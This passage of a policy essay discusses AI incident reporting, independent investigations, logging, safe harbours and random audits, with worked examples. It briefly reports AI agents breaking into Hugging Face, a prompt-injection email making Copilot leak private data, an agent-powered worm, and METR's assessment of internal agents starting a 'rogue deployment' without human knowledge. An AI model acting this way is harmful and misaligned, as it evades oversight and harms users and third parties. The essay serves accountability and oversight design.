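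The arrangement also resembles the old audit system in Gujarat, where auditors depended on the factories they inspected. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access and computing credits. It doesn't always defer to them. In November it judged that one of Anthropic's public risk reports "overall understates" how fast the company's AI development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could present its estimates, and an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

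OpenAI had a legitimate reason for some secrecy, since details of how it trains models are valuable to competitors. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, replied that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also care about intellectual property. Her comparison is a good argument against refusing all access, but it doesn't settle how much investigators should be free to publish about what they see.

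### The investigation at Anthropic

As written, METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes an initial eight-week term that the two sides can extend. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. In July, Anthropic had also said it was discussing letting METR run the models involved. That access would let METR repeat the resampling experiments itself, which the investigators at OpenAI could not do with the main model.

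Anthropic announced the agreement on September 9, so eight weeks from then would have ended in early November. As of late November, METR's list of publications, *Updates*, included no report on the incidents. It did include reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but those were separate projects. METR may just have needed longer, since Anthropic had said it would give METR as much time as it deemed necessary. For now, Anthropic's own search is the only evidence that there were no more than four such incidents.

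## Ways to make triggered evaluation reliable when developers file most reports

Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's search of its own records, and the same is true of most of what developers report. In September 2026, Zaheed Kara's policy brief for GovAI made seven recommendations to lawmakers in the US states and the EU:

1. Make near misses reportable.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
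3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent that took it.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

These measures would improve developers' reports and what happens after they are filed. They would help less with incidents that developers never notice, and none of them gives users or victims a way to report.

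### Reports from users, researchers, staff and deployers

Dai, Raji and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience with it. An administrator would combine the reports over time, perhaps with the sequential tests described earlier, and act when the combined reports met a set condition. The aim is to find patterns that no single user can see and that a newspaper would probably not cover.

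The proposal depends on analyzing reports together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from those findings. By contrast, officials who run the US vaccine database monitor it for side effects that are reported unusually often, and have found several that way.

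What the scheme can achieve depends on who runs it. A developer could check reports against its logs and fix the fault itself, but it could ignore the results or keep them secret. A hospital that ran a scheme for its own staff could change how they used a product and press the supplier to improve it. An outside group can use publicity or lawsuits, but it sees little apart from the reports and may run out of money. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, collected reports of YouTube recommendations that people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never confirmed that it had changed its algorithm as a result. Another outside check, the browser extension UberCheats, no longer exists.

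Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no AI reporting scheme in mainstream use that meets their definition. The public reporting channels in California and New York could become such schemes if the state offices had to combine the reports and act on them. The main objection is that the reports may be too few, too biased or too easy to fake, which is a good reason to use them to choose what to test rather than as proof of a fault.

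Outside researchers can report a flaw before it harms anyone. Developers usually handle such reports one at a time, so the reports reveal individual faults better than patterns. Researchers risk breaking a developer's terms of service. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends legal protection for good-faith testing, provided that testers follow established practices. Without that condition, a careless tester could cause damage and nobody would be liable.

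Staff can reveal what a company knows and has not reported. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for employees and bounties for whistleblowers. A protected channel might have brought the case of OpenAI's agents and the German wiki to an evaluator before employees went to Reuters. But fear of reprisal persists even when reports are anonymous, according to research that Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim review in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. If only six people attended a meeting, a description of what happened there may reveal who reported it.

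Deployers often hear about harm first. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. By that pattern, the patient in the invented clinic case would complain to the clinic. If the law required only developers to report, that complaint would go unreported unless the clinic passed it on.

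Deployers matter even more for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of a downloaded model has no logs of what it does on other people's machines. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore argues that reporting should cover everyone who supplies or deploys a model.

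*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining compulsory reports from companies with voluntary ones from professionals and the public. But more reporters mean more duplicates and paperwork. For cybersecurity incidents alone, 22 US federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. A single point of contact would help. The US Coast Guard runs one for events such as chemical spills and railway accidents, and passes each report to the right agency.

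### Near misses, usage figures and logs

Most safety incidents do no harm, so a law that covers only actual harm misses them. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

At that ratio, near misses can give a warning even if people report very few of them. If people reported one in a hundred, there would be three near-miss reports for every harmful event, and the chance that a report arrives before the first harm would be 75%. With only 30 near misses per harmful event, the chance would fall to about 23%.

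Kara would make reporting near misses a legal duty. Gailmard and colleagues would start with severe events only and extend the duty as the office gained capacity. These positions are easier to reconcile if the duty depends on who is reporting. The few companies that train frontier models could be required to send brief summaries of their near misses, while thousands of deployers could report theirs voluntarily. Wei and Heim found a consensus that companies should not be punished for near misses they report themselves.

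Gailmard and colleagues list the lack of usage figures as an unsolved problem for incident reporting. Developers could report the monthly number of conversations for each version of their models. This would probably take little extra work, since most developers already measure use. Developers may object that the figures are commercially sensitive, but the office receiving them could keep them confidential. Usage figures can't correct for differences in how closely developers monitor their systems, so developers should also state how they look for incidents and what share of activity they search.

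Evidence can disappear before an evaluator can examine it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers and deployers keep complete records of an agent's inputs and outputs, including its standing instructions, its written reasoning, and its exchanges with tools such as a web browser. Developers should also record the model's exact version and settings so that investigators can try to reproduce the incident.

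In 2025, security researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the email's hidden instructions for the user's own, or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. These are different faults, and fixing one might not fix the other. Copilot's written reasoning could help investigators distinguish them, but they would also need to rerun the model, as in Anthropic's incidents.

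Keeping everything would be expensive and invade users' privacy. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, and longer if an incident needs investigation or if the agent does risky work such as making purchases. At the time, Anthropic kept ordinary inputs and outputs for 30 days. That would be too short for an incident like the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic took about two months to detect. Some business customers also have agreements that the developer will store nothing by default. The law needs to set a minimum period because companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, as Wei and Heim warn.

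Logs are little use until someone knows whose agent was involved. Hugging Face announced its breach four days before OpenAI staff found evidence that their company's agents were responsible. If agents carried a reliable identifier, a victim could contact the developer immediately, although an agent or attacker trying to avoid detection might remove it.

A common format would make reports from different sources comparable. Dixon and Frase found that the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC, classify harms differently. They propose that one authority set a minimum list of fields, to which agencies for health, transport and other sectors could add their own. But standard categories can hide causes. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example of two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and one after it misread a stop sign. The crashes would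 look alike on a form that recorded only the type of accident and injury, so forms should also have room for a full description.

### Rewards for reporting and penalties for silence

Gailmard and colleagues propose a safe harbour for companies that report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which independent auditors would help detect.

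Some evidence suggests that legal protection encourages reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports couldn't be used in lawsuits. But the survey measured only what physicians expected to do, and AI companies have more to lose from publicity than doctors do.

The main objection to leniency is that it weakens deterrence. A promise of leniency that also covered lawsuits could leave victims unable to obtain evidence or compensation. As a compromise, the government could reduce its fines but leave victims' claims intact, though a company that feared lawsuits more than fines would have little reason to report. The models of self-reporting described earlier also suggest a smaller reduction in penalties for companies whose incidents were about to come out anyway.

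Confidentiality can encourage reports without reducing penalties for the underlying harm. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers on behalf of the US aviation regulator. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

NASA runs a similar programme for American railways, but it has worked much less well. Only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. A trusted recipient is therefore not enough. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete fiercely, few workers belong to unions, and harm can occur in almost any industry.

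AI companies already share some information privately. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but says it is unclear how they use it. The companies may learn from one another this way, but an outside evaluator can't rely on receiving the same information.

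Confidentiality also makes it harder to check reports against each other. Suppose a developer reports 25 incidents and its staff separately report 10, including 5 that the developer also reported. Capture–recapture would give an estimate of about 50 incidents in total. But if the confidential channel has removed dates and product names, nobody can find the five matches. Even if the matches could be found, 50 may be too high, because employees have most reason to report what their employer left out.

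The office that receives the reports could match developers' reports against employees' reports before removing any details. It could then tell evaluators which incidents the developer had left out, without naming the employees who reported them. The office would need to keep sensitive records secure, and employees would have to trust it. Companies have a weaker claim to anonymity than individuals do, and evaluators can't easily follow up a report if they don't know which company filed it.

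Penalties deal with companies that would stay silent despite these protections. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because the requirement led companies to improve their security. But some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts in which the attacker had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

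AI laws that define incidents narrowly encourage similar evasion. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive not to report, and they recommend making reports easier to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest. A higher penalty alone could discourage developers from looking for faults, so laws that require developers to report faults should also require them to look for them.

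These measures can work in combination even when each would fail alone. The table shows two changes to the earlier example of the chatbot that recommended dangerous doses.

| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8 million | $4.8 million | Silence |
| Evaluation costs $3 million instead of $5 million | $6 million | $4.8 million | Silence |
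| A 12.5% chance of a random audit | $8 million | $6.2 million | Silence |
| Both | $6 million | $6.2 million | Report |

The random audit raises the chance of discovery from 30% to about 39%, assuming that it always finds the incident and that discovery costs the developer the same however it happens. This makes silence riskier, so a modest reduction in the cost of reporting is enough to make the developer report.

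### Investigators the developer does not choose or pay

Dixon and Frase propose a permanent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend improvements. Unlike the outside investigators at OpenAI, the agency could set its own questions and dates. One model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The Board can't punish anyone, and Wei and Heim think this has made companies more willing to cooperate.

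An AI agency would need the legal power to obtain logs and rerun models. Without it, the agency would depend on developers' goodwill, as METR does. It would also need expert staff, who are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at organisations that specialise in evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Many other experts own shares in the companies they would have to investigate. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone leading an audit from holding shares in the company, but would let other team members hold them if they disclosed it.

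With so few investigators, a severity threshold is unavoidable, but one based on actual harm would exclude every near miss. Kara avoids this by including sufficiently serious near misses. The office would then have to judge how much harm an event could have caused if, for example, one safeguard had failed or the agent had reached a different target. Two assessors might disagree, and a developer's first report may understate the danger. Outside reviewers could briefly examine the logs to decide which cases deserve a full investigation.

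Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the developer, which gives auditors a reason to please their client:

- insurers
- a fund that a regulator administers
- an industry levy
- business customers in high-stakes sectors

They consider payment by insurers or regulators especially promising but don't yet recommend any single arrangement, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. The Gujarat experiment provides some of the best evidence available, although it can't isolate the effect of payment. Insurers have good reason to measure risk accurately, but mainly for losses they might have to pay, and they may care much less about harm to people who never make a claim. A levy would cover those harms too, but the body that collected it would have to be independent of the companies that paid it.

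Limits on how much an auditor earns from one client would not work well in such a small industry. In other fields the limit is typically 10% or 15% of annual fees. An auditing firm whose only clients were five AI companies paying equal fees would get 20% of its income from each, above either limit.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. Financial auditors have similar rules. This would discourage secrecy, although someone would have to settle disputes about which secrets were legitimate.

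An investigation improves safety only if somebody acts on its findings. Kara would have regulators check that developers carry out their planned fixes and make sure other companies learn from them. Checking the fixes would also test the diagnosis, because if the same fault returned after the repair, the investigators had probably missed part of the cause.

### Random audits and scheduled assessments

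Random audits don't depend on someone noticing an incident, as the designs so far mostly do. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), which discusses a New York City law requiring bias audits of hiring software, warns that auditors rely on data from the companies they audit. It proposes that regulators fully re-evaluate a small percentage of audited systems, working together with each system's developers and auditors to run it and check that the data came from the system in actual use.

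Random audits can detect a common problem with few cases, but they are much less likely to catch a rare one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes testing whether staff at AI companies understand research that AI has done for them. If a quarter of the work would fail such an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 1% of systems had a serious fault, 17 audits would have about a 16% chance of finding one.

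Scheduled assessments examine a company at set times, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Brundage and colleagues recommend yearly or half-yearly reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions. New releases and serious incidents would prompt extra reviews, and automated tests would continuously monitor how models behave. An audit's conclusions would lapse if the company changed something important that they depended on.

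METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an early example of a scheduled assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not have made the deployment hard to shut down.

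No incident report prompted this work, which identified a risk from internal agents months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the work didn't replace a search for past incidents, since Anthropic's January incident wasn't discovered until August.

The companies saw a draft of METR's public report a week before publication and could comment on it. They could not veto the report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but they decided which non-public information METR could include. METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly to preserve its working relationships.

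The pilot's most serious weakness was that any company could withdraw without the public knowing, until it approved the use of its confidential information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left after seeing unfavourable results. METR offered this option to persuade companies to join, and said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. A compulsory assessment would remove the option, but would require a law. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

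### Dividing 100 weeks of evaluation

An evaluation office could combine several of these designs. In an invented example, an office is responsible for 260 AI systems. People have filed reports about 60 of them and none about the other 200. The office has 100 weeks of staff time a year, and each evaluation takes a week.

The office first randomly selects 25 of the 200 systems with no reports. From the other 175, it picks the 15 with the most users. It spends the remaining 60 weeks on the systems with reports.

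| How the office chose the systems | Weeks | Serious faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 60 | 30 |
| Random draw from the 200 silent systems | 25 | 5 |
| Most widely used of the remaining silent systems | 15 | 6 |

Five of the 25 randomly drawn systems, or 20%, had serious faults. If the same rate holds for all 200, about 40 silent systems are faulty. Because the sample is small, the 95% range is wide, from about 9% to 39%, or 18 to 78 systems, using the Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples. Even at the low end, more than a third of all faulty systems would have had no reports.

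The office must leave the 15 widely used systems out of this estimate because it didn't choose them at random. If it counted them, it would find 11 faults in 40 systems and estimate 55 faulty systems instead of 40. It spends those 15 weeks on widely used systems to protect the most people. The random draw gives a little-used system the same chance of selection as one with millions of users, so the office can use it to estimate how many systems are faulty, but not how much harm they cause.

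The estimate also assumes that a week is long enough to find any serious fault. If evaluators find only half of the serious faults, the true share is probably closer to 40%. The office could check this by having a second team re-examine a few systems that passed.

Random audits find fewer faults in the short run. Half of the evaluations that followed reports found a serious fault, so another 25 report-led evaluations might have found 12 or 13, compared with 5 from the random draw. The difference would probably be smaller in practice, because the office would already have followed its strongest leads. But the office also learns from random audits roughly how many faults its reports miss.

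The office can use the results to divide its time the following year. If about half of the randomly drawn systems had been faulty, the same share as among reported systems, then reports would be no better than chance at identifying faulty systems. The office should then move weeks from reported systems to widely used ones without reports. If none of the 25 had been faulty, the true share could still be as high as 13%, or about 27 systems. The office could then safely reduce the random draw but not end it, because the next year's systems may be different and a new fault may not produce any reports.
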